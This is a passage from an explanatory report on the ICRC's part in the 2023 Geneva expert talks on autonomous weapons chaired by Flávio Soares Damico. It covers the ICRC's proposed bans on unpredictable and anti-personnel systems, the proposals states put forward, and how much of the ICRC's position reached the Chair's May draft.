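# The ICRC in the 2023 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons chaired by Flávio Soares Damico

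## What was the 2023 expert group, and what part could the ICRC play in it?

The 2023 expert group was a meeting of states that discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for ten days in March and May. Once someone has activated them, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The group was part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms, and the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico chaired it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, took part as an observer. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest.

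### The weapons and the law

States had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon in 2023, and the ICRC worked with its own. *Autonomous weapons* (2022), an ICRC statement on the previous year's talks, explains how such a weapon operates. After a person activates it, its sensors take in information about the surroundings, and the weapon starts a strike when that information fits a "target profile", a generalised pattern of sensor data such as the outline of a tank or the heat of a vehicle's engine. The person who activates the weapon may know what kind of thing it will hit, but not which one, or exactly when and where. This definition can include a fairly crude device with no artificial intelligence, but it excludes a drone whose pilot picks each target, however sophisticated the drone's software.

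Diplomats at the CCW speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin's review for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, leaves out the word "lethal" because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, and these weapons can also wound people or wreck equipment. The ICRC also leaves the word out.

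International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting, applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. Three of its rules recur throughout the 2023 debate. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, so a gunner may shoot at an army truck but not at a civilian bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so an air force may not destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one lookout on the roof. The rule of precautions in attack requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as striking a weapons factory at night, after the workers have gone home. Applying these rules means judging a particular place at a particular moment, and a weapon that reacts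 to a generalised pattern makes that judgement harder.

### The CCW and the ban on blinding lasers

IHL already covers every weapon, but the ICRC says states created the CCW because IHL's general principles had not always been enough to prevent severe harm from certain arms. The treaty's framework convention sets out the procedural rules, and its protocols contain the bans and restrictions. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 126 states had joined by July 2023. The five protocols deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol on a category of conventional weapon that the existing ones do not cover. A rule on autonomous weapons could therefore be added to the CCW instead of requiring a new treaty from scratch, and in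 2022 eleven states, including Argentina and the Philippines, submitted a draft "Protocol VI".

Supporters of a ban most readily cite the precedent of Protocol IV, which states adopted in Vienna in October 1995. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, a history, the ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield. It came only just in time, because that spring the Chinese company Norinco had offered a portable laser for sale at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among its uses. A rifle-mounted American laser that could blind at up to a kilometre was also about to go into production for the US army.

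The ICRC had held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on whether armies would build blinding laser weapons, what the weapons would do to their victims, and whether existing law already forbade them. It published the findings, lobbied governments and submitted its own text, which opened with the words "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". The text failed because several governments would accept a ban on blinding with lasers but not on blinding as such, and because states that relied on lasers to measure range or mark targets wanted protection for soldiers who blinded someone by accident. Ten states also wanted to outlaw production, but four spoke against it and the conference dropped the idea.

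The ICRC got its way on a smaller point. The United States had proposed the phrase "specifically designed", which the French took to mean "exclusively", while the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC's delegate objected that a prohibition should not depend on an ambiguous word and urged the conference to say explicitly, as the Americans intended, that the ban covers a weapon even if blinding is only one of its functions. The conference agreed, which shows that an observer could influence the wording of a ban, though not decide its scope.

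The ICRC (2026) still points to Protocol IV as proof that early action on a weapon works. The comparison is imperfect because governments in 1995 gave up a device that few armies had and kept the lasers they valued. Autonomy is a way of operating that engineers can build into many kinds of weapon, so a ban has to separate prohibited from permitted uses of a technology that armed forces want. The drafters of Protocol IV faced a milder version of this problem. Speakers at a 2022 webinar hosted by UNODA recalled that the drafters had to forbid blinding without hindering the civilian and other military uses of lasers.

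### Talks that a single state could stop

The parties to the CCW first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016, the treaty's Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group is open to every party to the convention. It first met in November 2017, and by 2019 it had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which reaffirmed, among other things, that IHL applies to these weapons.

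The group works by consensus, which in UN practice means that a text is adopted if no state objects. States often voice reservations about a text without objecting to its adoption, according to a legal note for the UN World Conference on Disaster Risk Reduction. But because the group never votes, a single objection is enough to block a report. If one government refuses a sentence that almost every other delegation accepts, the chair must cut it or end the session without a report. At the Review Conference of December 2021, after a move to block its proposal on incendiary weapons, Ireland complained that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states", according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

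The talks on autonomous weapons had run into the same difficulty that year. Boulanin describes how Russia, joined by India and Cuba in particular, opposed most of the draft report. The Belgian chair had to turn it into a summary under his sole responsibility, so it committed nobody.

There is still a case for the consensus rule. France, India and the United States continued to regard the CCW as the right forum, and a protocol that the major military powers have accepted constrains the armies most likely to field the weapon. Protocol IV is the best evidence for this view. The ICRC expected the conference that adopted it to require consensus too, and the United States opposed a new protocol until three weeks before the conference opened, when its defence department announced a change of policy after pressure from members of Congress and campaigners. The rule works when the reluctant government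 can be won over. Peter Herby, a consultant on humanitarian disarmament who spoke at the UNODA webinar, compared the rule to the method used in Cold War negotiations on strategic weapons and thought the CCW might now need a different method.

### Damico's first year in the chair

Damico took over as chair in 2022. His first session opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and on the third day delegations were still arguing about whether and how to meet. He turned the session into an informal meeting, which freed it from the normal rules of procedure and let states discuss one another's written proposals. In July he put forward a draft based on what those proposals had in common. Russia spent much of its speaking time on formalities, and Cuba and India sometimes joined in. Boulanin writes that most of the draft's original language was gone by the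 end.

The conclusions that survived in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) are short. The group restated existing law, recognising that a state bears international responsibility for its wrongful acts, including any that involve autonomous weapons, and that states, and the people who plan and conduct attacks, must comply with IHL. It also listed five options that delegations had raised, from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures, without choosing among them, and recommended that work continue in 2023.

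The ICRC regretted this outcome. It praised Damico's "tireless efforts" and saw common ground in his July draft, including a recognition that armed forces must never use some types of autonomous weapon. But it objected that the adopted conclusions neither acknowledged the specific challenges of these weapons nor gave any direction on how to address them. In a 2023 statement the ICRC repeated its regret but said the international tone for the new year was encouraging, because more than thirty states had just jointly called for the urgent negotiation of a treaty.

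### The 2023 mandate and calendar

The parties to the CCW set the terms for 2023 at their annual meeting in November 2022. Under the mandate published by UNODA, the group was to "intensify the consideration of proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking the treaty's existing protocols into account as an example. The reference to existing protocols left room for a new one, but "possible measures" did not commit anyone to negotiating it. Reaching Critical Will's *No meaningful progress at the UN Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), an account by a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that most delegations had asked for a concrete commitment to elaborate proposals or negotiate a protocol. Many had also asked for twenty days of meetings, while Russia insisted on ten.

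The group met for ten days, on 6–10 March and 15–19 May 2023. Soares Damico devoted the March session to debate on six topics, including definitions, IHL and possible prohibitions, human control, and legal reviews of new weapons. In *Closing Remarks of the Chair*, Soares Damico (2023) counted 57 speakers on definitions and 44 on IHL, but only 20 on accountability. He also admitted the "hard truth" that delegations still disagreed on whether existing IHL was sufficient. That was the central question for the ICRC, since a government that thinks current law is enough has little reason to accept a new ban.

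The May session was meant to agree on a report. "March builds May", Damico told delegates, and between the sessions he planned two online consultations, on 20 April and 2 May, about preliminary sections of his draft. His influence lay in this preparatory work, because a chair hears everyone, decides which ideas go into the first text and proposes compromises when delegations get stuck. A chair cannot adopt anything himself, and Damico acknowledged that the parties would decide the shape of any rules. His draft, titled *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (United Nations, 2023), was ready before the May session opened.

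### The ICRC's place in the room

The ICRC was founded in Geneva in 1863. It is not a UN agency, but unlike an ordinary campaign group, it has the right to visit prisoners of war under the Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of IHL. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which governments helped to adopt, also require it to work for the faithful application of IHL and prepare possible developments of that law. Proposing new rules on weapons is therefore part of its job. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the states party to the CCW recognised its "crucial role" and encouraged it to lend its expertise to future meetings.

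The ICRC is formally an observer. Under the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), its representatives may take part in the deliberations, in particular so that states can draw on their knowledge. Non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and submit papers, but they may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. In 2023 the expert group applied the rules of the 2021 Review Conference, and the ICRC again took part, alongside the European Union and the UN's disarmament research institute.

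The ICRC could make statements, circulate papers and suggest wording, but it had no part in the consensus, so it could not block a weak report or keep a sentence in the text once a state had objected. For its ideas to carry any weight in the negotiations, governments had to adopt them as their own. Some did. Boulanin names Argentina and Palestine among those that, like the ICRC, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

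The ICRC took part as an observer, and observers could be made to leave. On 19 May, the last scheduled day, Russia asked for them to leave an informal meeting on the draft report. The ICRC was in the room at the time, according to *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Many states opposed the request, but Damico ruled that the observers had to go. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), by Article 36, another campaign group, confirms that observer states and international organisations had to leave along with civil society. The remaining delegations finished the report in the early hours of 20 May. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that at the parties' annual meeting that November, Russia argued that observers,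 including the ICRC, should speak only in informal sessions.

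## Which autonomous weapons did the ICRC want banned, and why?

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with binding restrictions on all others (ICRC, 2021). It repeated these demands in *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023), its statement to the March session in Geneva. The ICRC had been calling for international limits since 2015, but until 2021 it had left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practices.

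Both bans would mostly have preserved existing military practice. In 2021 militaries were using autonomous weapons mainly against objects, such as enemy radars or missiles heading for a warship. Most operated autonomously only for short periods, away from civilians and under an operator who could stop them. Apart from landmines, the ICRC knew of none in use against people. But remote-controlled "sentry guns" at certain borders and bases could already identify human targets, though they needed a person's permission to fire, and manufacturers had offered versions that could fire without it. The ICRC warned that many remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous with only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

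### Weapons whose effects the user cannot predict

The first ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, so the ban is aimed at those that leave the user too uncertain about their effects to obey the law.

The ICRC's legal argument starts from customary IHL, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. It prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon over a town without being able to tell what will trigger it cannot apply distinction, because the trigger may be an army truck or a bus. The commander also cannot judge proportionality without knowing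 what the weapon will destroy and who will be nearby, or take precautions when there is no particular target to verify and nobody in particular to warn. The ICRC concludes that a weapon which puts its users in this position in normal use is already unlawful.

The word "explained" covers both the legal review of a new weapon before an army adopts it and any investigation after an attack. Lawyers cannot judge whether a weapon is lawful if they cannot tell how it works, and investigators will struggle to hold anyone responsible if nobody can say why it struck a particular person or object.

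The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, says that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge at activation whether every possible strike would be lawful, because nobody intervenes afterwards. The judgement must cover the whole area and time in which the weapon is active, and any change of circumstances that the user could reasonably foresee. The user must also understand how the weapon's sensors behave at night, in bad weather or when the enemy tries to deceive them. Without this knowledge, the ICRC says, using the weapon is "tantamount to blind firing".

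The 2025 paper also gives separate legal grounds for "designed" and "used". If the design prevents users from predicting the weapon's effects, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and no army may use it anywhere. A soundly designed weapon can still be used in an indiscriminate attack, for instance if a commander sets it to strike troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it.

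Machine learning makes this ban harder to define. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, its adviser Neil Davison writes that the ban should include weapons that learn targets during use, and "perhaps" all weapons controlled by machine learning. A weapon that revises its model of a target after activation may attack things that neither the reviewers nor the commander considered, and the earlier tests no longer apply to the weapon in use. The ICRC adds that such a change requires a new legal review, which an army could hardly carry out during an attack.

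Davison's "perhaps" concerns weapons whose software finishes learning before the weapon is activated. Machine-learning software builds its own model of a task from training data, and people often cannot work out why the model produces a particular result. Davison probably hesitates to include all such weapons because an army can at least test a model that no longer changes. In 2025 the ICRC still did not include them all, writing only that weapons incorporating machine learning are "likely" to have unpredictable effects. It also added certain swarms to its examples, because a commander may be able to estimate only the probabilities of how many weapons will behave together.

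Lawyers disagree about where to draw this line. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) drew on a workshop that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held for 27 legal experts in November 2022. The participants broadly agreed that a "predictably unpredictable" weapon, such as one that attacks everything that moves, would be unlawful. Several thought that a weapon that keeps learning would be indiscriminate however an army used it, but a few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if the army tested and reviewed that ability first. Most recognised that IHL sets no standard of predictability. The United States accepts some uncertainty about when and where a weapon will strike, as long as the weapon keeps to its target profile and a set area.

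The word "sufficiently" leaves this disagreement open. States could adopt the ICRC's ban and still argue about which weapons it covers, unless they also agreed how much a user must be able to foresee.

### Weapons that target people

The second ban would cover autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". It would include a sentry gun that shoots everyone who crosses a marked line, even if its behaviour were entirely predictable. The ICRC gives both an ethical and a legal reason for this ban.

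The ethical reason is that a machine process replaces a human decision to kill. A soldier who aims a rifle at someone decides to shoot that person and bears moral responsibility for it, whereas an anti-personnel autonomous weapon fires at whoever matches its target profile, without any human having considered that particular victim. The ICRC calls this "death by algorithm" and considers it an affront to human dignity. It also points out that a soldier may choose to spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill, and that a machine process removes this chance of restraint. The State of Palestine's *Proposal for the Normative and Operational Framework on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) similarly objects to reducing a person to data such as body shape, temperature or gait. This argument would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

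It is less clear why the ethical argument should stop at weapons that target people directly. When an autonomous weapon destroys a tank, it may also kill a crew whom nobody individually chose to kill. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that people who share its concern do not always say whether that concern should rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target them. Its 2018 report *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* had called the type of target perhaps the most important factor. But the ICRC draws the line at weapons that target people because the ethical concerns are "most acute" there, which is a difference of degree. The legal argument gives a firmer reason to treat a tank and a foot soldier differently.

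A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a person's legal status depends on conduct and intention. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered or are too badly wounded or sick to fight. The ICRC argued in 2021 that direct participation, surrender and incapacity take too many forms for a standard target profile to capture. A person's status can also change after a commander activates a weapon and before it strikes.

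The ICRC added examples in 2025. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy becomes a lawful target during the theft. A sensor might record the same movements in both cases. It may also fail to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, whereas Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate.

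In 2025 the ICRC added another concern, about swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury. Such swarms could be expected to keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight. The ICRC says using them may break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors.

The State of Palestine argued that armies could not avoid these problems by using the weapons only where there are no civilians, because medical staff and wounded fighters, whom the law also protects, could still be in the area. It added that such a policy would shift the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians, who would have to stay away.

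The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which an anti-personnel autonomous weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations, but it does not say that such a weapon could never be lawful. Bruun and colleagues report that a number of states and experts attribute this risk to the limits of current technology, and think that machines might come to recognise people's status as well as humans do, or better. Such progress would weaken the legal argument for a ban but not the ethical one. The 2025 paper mentions ethical objections when it recommends the ban but treats ethics as outside its scope, so its case rests mostly on the legal argument.

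### Limits on all other autonomous weapons

Weapons outside the two bans would remain lawful, with restrictions. The ICRC's first restriction would limit targets to military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as radars and warships. A weapon tuned to a submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one set to hit ordinary utility trucks driven by soldiers may also hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

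The ICRC also asked for limits on how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it can make. The longer a weapon stays active and the further it ranges, the more likely circumstances are to change after the commander has judged the attack lawful. These limits would make it easier to satisfy the first ban, because a weapon active for ten minutes over a small stretch of sea can do fewer unexpected things. The ICRC also wanted autonomous weapons kept away from places where civilians or civilian objects are present. It wanted a person to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

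The 2021 text proposed the limits on targets and on places with civilians only as examples, introducing each with "such as". By 2025 the ICRC wanted both as firm rules, but it had made its demand for supervision more flexible, asking for it "to the maximum extent feasible". Where supervision and timely intervention are not feasible, the ICRC would require the weapon to have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

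### What would be new law

Much of the first ban restates existing law. IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, so a treaty would mainly clarify which autonomous weapons fall under those rules. The ICRC says that rigorous legal reviews should already lead states to impose many of its proposed limits. It still wants a treaty because states disagree about which limits existing law requires.

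The ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be a new general rule. IHL would forbid many uses of these weapons, but no existing rule forbids them simply because they target people. The closest precedent for the ICRC's proposal is the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, which prohibits mines triggered by a person but not anti-vehicle mines.

Some of the restrictions would also go beyond existing law. IHL allows an attack on a civilian building that enemy troops are using, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and it allows attacks near civilians if the expected harm is not excessive. Under the ICRC's proposal, a commander could not use an autonomous weapon for either kind of attack, even with good reason to think the attack lawful.

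### The objections in March 2023

Russia opposed the bans on principle. It had written in a 2021 working paper that IHL did not need to be "modernized or adapted" for these weapons. According to *Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson 2023), a critical account by a disarmament campaigner, Russia argued at the March session that states need to ban a weapon only if there is clear evidence that nobody could ever use it in line with IHL. Russia reasoned that since many highly autonomous weapons were already in operation, it might be possible to use all such weapons lawfully in some circumstances.

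Existing weapons prove less than Russia suggested. A gun that defends a ship against missiles shows that some autonomous weapons can be lawful, which the ICRC accepts, but it is weak evidence about a weapon that targets people in a city. States have also banned weapons that someone could conceivably use lawfully. In 1996 they agreed rules for landmines that included fencing and monitoring minefields, but the following year most of them decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. On the opening day of the March session, Sri Lanka (2023) similarly said that the protocol on blinding lasers would have been unnecessary if existing law were adequate. The precedents give less reason to expect that military powers would join a ban. The ICRC itself acknowledges that these powers' reluctance to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do has hampered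 efforts to eliminate the mines.

Palestine told those who thought existing law was sufficient that almost every delegation valued qualities such as predictability and explainability, but that IHL did not codify them because its drafters had not had to deal with autonomy. It also asked delegates to imagine that they did not know which country they represented, whether it made or imported weapons, or whether it was at war. The United States replied that states should "trust the process", in which every delegation would naturally bring its own perspective.

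According to Acheson, Israel objected that IHL does not require human control over weapons or prescribe how states must comply with its rules. Mexico and Chile replied that if weapons needed no regulation beyond general IHL, the CCW and other disarmament treaties would have no justification. Their reply answers the claim that new rules are unnecessary, but it does not show that human control is already a legal duty. Israel did not propose to leave people out altogether, and had told an earlier session that human judgment would "always be an integral part" of any process involving these weapons (Israel, 2019).

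The ICRC can make its case without a general duty of human control because IHL places obligations on people, including "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC asks whether these people can fulfil their obligations with a particular weapon. It agrees with the United States and Britain that a person may make the legal judgement before the weapon strikes, but they disagree about how long that judgement remains valid. The ICRC's limits on time and area are meant to keep the time between judgement and strike short and the possible outcomes few.

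The United States and Japan argued that autonomy could improve compliance with IHL. Japan said that faster data processing would help armed forces distinguish targets and strike them more accurately. Venezuela replied that the purpose of IHL was to limit suffering and that unregulated weapons lead to violations. The ICRC had already responded to the compliance argument in 2021. It rejected the usual comparison between humans and machines because humans use both kinds of weapon. It instead compared people attacking targets they have chosen with people using weapons whose specific targets they have not chosen, and said the second method always makes the effects harder to foresee. Armies could still use new technology to improve accuracy while a person picks the target.

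This reply shows that better data processing does not by itself justify letting a weapon select its own targets, but it does not prove that autonomous weapons would always cause more civilian harm. The ICRC infers that harm from how the weapons work, without measuring how often soldiers and machines make mistakes in comparable attacks. A weapon with very good sensors might do better than a tired soldier in some of them. The American and Japanese argument is strongest for attacks on distinctive military objects, many of which the ICRC would still allow. It is weaker against the ban on targeting people, because a lower error rate would not answer the ethical objection.

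## What did the ICRC ask for in March and May 2023, and how much reached the Chair's draft?

In March, the ICRC asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and a ban on those that target people. Damico's May draft included much of the first ban but not the second, which was therefore missing before the final bargaining began.

### The ICRC's appeals from February to May

Before the 2023 Geneva sessions, the ICRC made its case in San José, Costa Rica, where Latin American and Caribbean states met on 23 and 24 February to discuss autonomous weapons. Spoljaric Egger (2023), in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, asked them for binding rules that would "specifically prohibit" both kinds of weapon. She also recalled that many of them had helped to stop weaker standards at the CCW from undermining the ban on cluster munitions. States had negotiated that ban outside the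 CCW, so she was hinting that they could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside Geneva too.

The conference adopted a communiqué calling for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument "with prohibitions and regulations". Less than two weeks later, in its statement to the March session, the ICRC welcomed the communiqué and noted that some of the states behind it had not joined the CCW. Most of the encouraging signs it listed came from outside the expert group, including a joint statement by 70 states at the UN General Assembly in October 2022. The ICRC also repeated its regret over the group's 2022 conclusions and closed by telling states to "act now" to ban some autonomous weapons and limit all others.

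The ICRC does not appear to have submitted its own text for a ban in 2023, since the six working papers that UNODA lists for that year all came from states. It had submitted one in the earlier talks on blinding lasers.

ICRC president Spoljaric made another appeal on 26 April, between Damico's two online consultations, at a conference organised by Luxembourg's defence directorate. In *Risks from the unconstrained use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict*, she described loitering weapons, which circle over an area before striking a target. She said operators still chose the targets for most of these weapons, but some armed forces and manufacturers intended to let them strike autonomously. She compared this with anti-personnel mines, whose users do not choose who sets them off or when. With a mobile autonomous weapon, the user may not know exactly where the strike will happen either.

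Spoljaric called for a binding treaty, which she said the ICRC does not do "often, or lightly", and urged other European states to prioritise it. Unlike in Costa Rica, she did not spell out the two bans. She may have wanted European governments to commit to a treaty before arguing about its contents, although her comparison with mines points towards a ban on targeting people.

UNOG's *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2023), a log kept by the UN Office at Geneva under the previous year's title, shows that the ICRC also spoke during the May session, on the morning of Tuesday 16 May. It spoke for 55 seconds, then Russia spoke for almost five minutes. Damico then gave the floor back to the ICRC, which spoke for a little over four minutes. The log records only names and times, but it looks like Russia objected to an observer speaking at that point and Damico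 did not accept the objection. No text of the ICRC's remarks seems to be public, so the main record of what it asked for in these months is its March statement, its president's speeches and the statement it issued after the May session.

### Which proposals contained the bans

By the end of the March session, Soares Damico had counted ten proposals left over from 2022 and five new ones. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, show that the older ones differed widely. Chile and Mexico wanted a binding instrument, France and Germany outlined measures for each state to apply nationally, and Britain suggested a manual on existing law. At an online consultation on 20 February, Stop Killer Robots complained that the proposals did not sufficiently incorporate a ban on targeting people, according to Varella (2023), in *Report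 on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation*.

Two of the papers submitted in March did address it. The State of Palestine wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", almost the ICRC's own wording, and any target profile that represents a human being. It also proposed a ban on weapons that nobody can use with "meaningful human control", which it said requires a weapon to be predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable, and traceable (meaning that people can be held responsible for what it does). Under Palestine's proposal, a weapon would still count as autonomous if an operator merely clicked to accept a target without considering what it was.

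Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) would have required the people who authorise an attack to understand what triggers the weapon, assess the setting in which it will operate, and limit its duration, area and number of strikes enough to judge the likely outcome. Austria would have prohibited any weapon that could not meet all three conditions, because its effects could not be "adequately explained, predicted or sufficiently controlled". This is very close to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

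The ICRC objects on grounds of dignity to all autonomous weapons that target people. Austria proposed to ban only those that select and engage persons "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". A government that believed its own sentry guns did not violate human dignity could have accepted Austria's wording and kept them.

Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) would have banned weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain. It did not explicitly ban anti-personnel weapons, but it would have limited the targets of permitted weapons to "only objects which are military objectives by nature". Because soldiers are not objects, this limit, applied strictly, would have had much the same effect as the ICRC's second ban. Pakistan would also have allowed the weapons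 to operate only where there were no civilians, as the ICRC wanted.

The United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea had instead proposed non-binding principles and good practices in 2022. Their new paper, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), looked more like a treaty and had "prohibitions" in its subtitle, but under its last article it created no legal obligation. According to Acheson, Canada argued in March that such guidelines did not rule out a later treaty.

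The six states' draft articles would have let armies develop only autonomous weapons whose effects they could anticipate and control as distinction and proportionality required. This overlaps with the ICRC's first ban, although it ties the standard to existing law. The articles prohibited weapons designed to target civilians, but not weapons designed to target soldiers. They also provided for weapons that operate within a particular location to keep the enemy out. These could include a sentry gun that fires at anyone crossing a line, which is one of the clearest examples of what the ICRC wants to ban.

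Russia's paper presented a 2022 policy document on how its armed forces develop and use weapons with artificial intelligence, and did not support either ban. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* describes the document as internal guidelines on human accountability and as part of Russia's view that existing law is sufficient.

The remaining proposal, the draft Protocol VI, was the only one of these texts already written as an addition to the CCW. Anand and Puscas describe seven articles, including prohibitions and regulations, legal reviews of weapons, and an annual conference where parties would report on their compliance. At its launch in 2022, the ambassador at the Philippine Mission in Geneva presented it as a way to prevent machines from "reducing humans to mere data sets", an argument close to the ICRC's ethical case. The campaigners' complaint in February nevertheless applied to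 this draft, as it did to the other proposals then under discussion. In 2023 Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined the sponsors, bringing their number to fourteen, and the group submitted a new version. The new version was not yet in the list of papers attached to Damico's draft of 6 May.

By the May session, states that disagreed on much else, including whether a treaty was necessary, supported the idea that armies should not use weapons whose effects they cannot foresee. A ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons had much less support. Palestine proposed one outright, Austria proposed a qualified version and Pakistan approached it indirectly, but neither the American-led group nor Russia included one.

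### Damico's alternative to banning categories

Many delegations favoured a "two-tier" approach, banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. According to Acheson, France would have banned only "fully autonomous" weapons that operate outside any human control and chain of command. The campaign group Article 36 called this boundary "fantastical". It is hard to think of a weapon that France's ban would cover, because people have to build and deploy every weapon.

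Other delegations doubted that the group should ban any category of weapon. In his closing remarks in March, Soares Damico said they feared stigmatising new technologies and saw no clear technical basis for a prohibition. He responded by looking for "positive commitments". States might commit themselves not to develop or use systems that humans cannot control or supervise, instead of "prohibiting a category of systems based on its characteristics". They could make further commitments on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the ability to intervene.

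This approach suited the ICRC's first ban reasonably well, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has little control over it. It did not suit the second, a ban on targeting people, which would apply however well people could predict and supervise the weapon. Damico did not mention it in his summary of the week's debate. He gave no reason, but he was looking for language that every government could accept, and this ban had influential opponents.

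### What the Chair's draft took from the ICRC's demands

The Chair's draft, dated 6 May, offered "elements for possible measures and other options". Even where it used the word "must", it would not have bound states as a treaty would, because it was a draft report by a group of experts. Four of its provisions bear most directly on what the ICRC wanted.

Under paragraph 19, the measures should address weapons that, once activated, can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets" without further human intervention. The ICRC's definition is similar but refers only to selecting targets and applying force to them. If a weapon had to do all four things to qualify, a simple device that fires when something trips its sensor might fall outside the rules because it doesn't track targets.

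Paragraph 20, the nearest thing to a ban, said that states must not deploy or use these weapons if their effects in attacks "cannot be anticipated and controlled", as IHL requires in the circumstances. The core of this wording came from the American-led draft articles, where it described how states should develop weapons. Damico turned it into a limit on deployment and use, which brought it closer to the ICRC's position. But he left out development, whereas the ICRC wanted to rule out weapons *designed* so that nobody can predict their effects. The reference to IHL also left room for disagreement, since governments that think existing law permits a good deal of uncertainty could read the paragraph that way.

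The demand that people should understand and be able to explain a weapon's effects appeared in paragraph 21(d) of Damico's draft. States were to ensure that a system was "sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable, and traceable", the same list, in the same order, that Palestine had used to define meaningful human control. Palestine would have prohibited a weapon that failed on any of these points. Damico's draft weakened the list considerably by making it one of several "possible measures, where appropriate", but it still gave states a set of qualities to test a weapon against.

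Paragraph 23 required that those responsible for using a weapon be able, "where feasible", to interrupt, disable or otherwise control it as necessary to comply with the law. The draft thus included much of the supervision the ICRC had demanded, but made an exception for cases where such control was not feasible. Another provision called for measures to limit how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates. The ICRC had also asked for these limits, but the provision set no maximum.

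The draft included very little of what the ICRC wanted on targets. Paragraph 21(a) called for measures to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" the types of target a system can engage, a phrase taken word for word from the American-led articles, but it did not specify which types. An army could have complied by programming a weapon to attack only people in enemy uniform, which the ICRC would prohibit, or only tanks, which the ICRC would allow. Nothing else in the draft prohibited anti-personnel autonomous weapons or limited targets to military objectives by nature.

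Damico also did not propose opening treaty negotiations. He recommended that the expert group continue in 2024 and develop "a single set of measures" by consensus. This was more definite than the existing instruction to elaborate "possible measures", but it left open what legal form the measures would take.

### The negotiations behind closed doors

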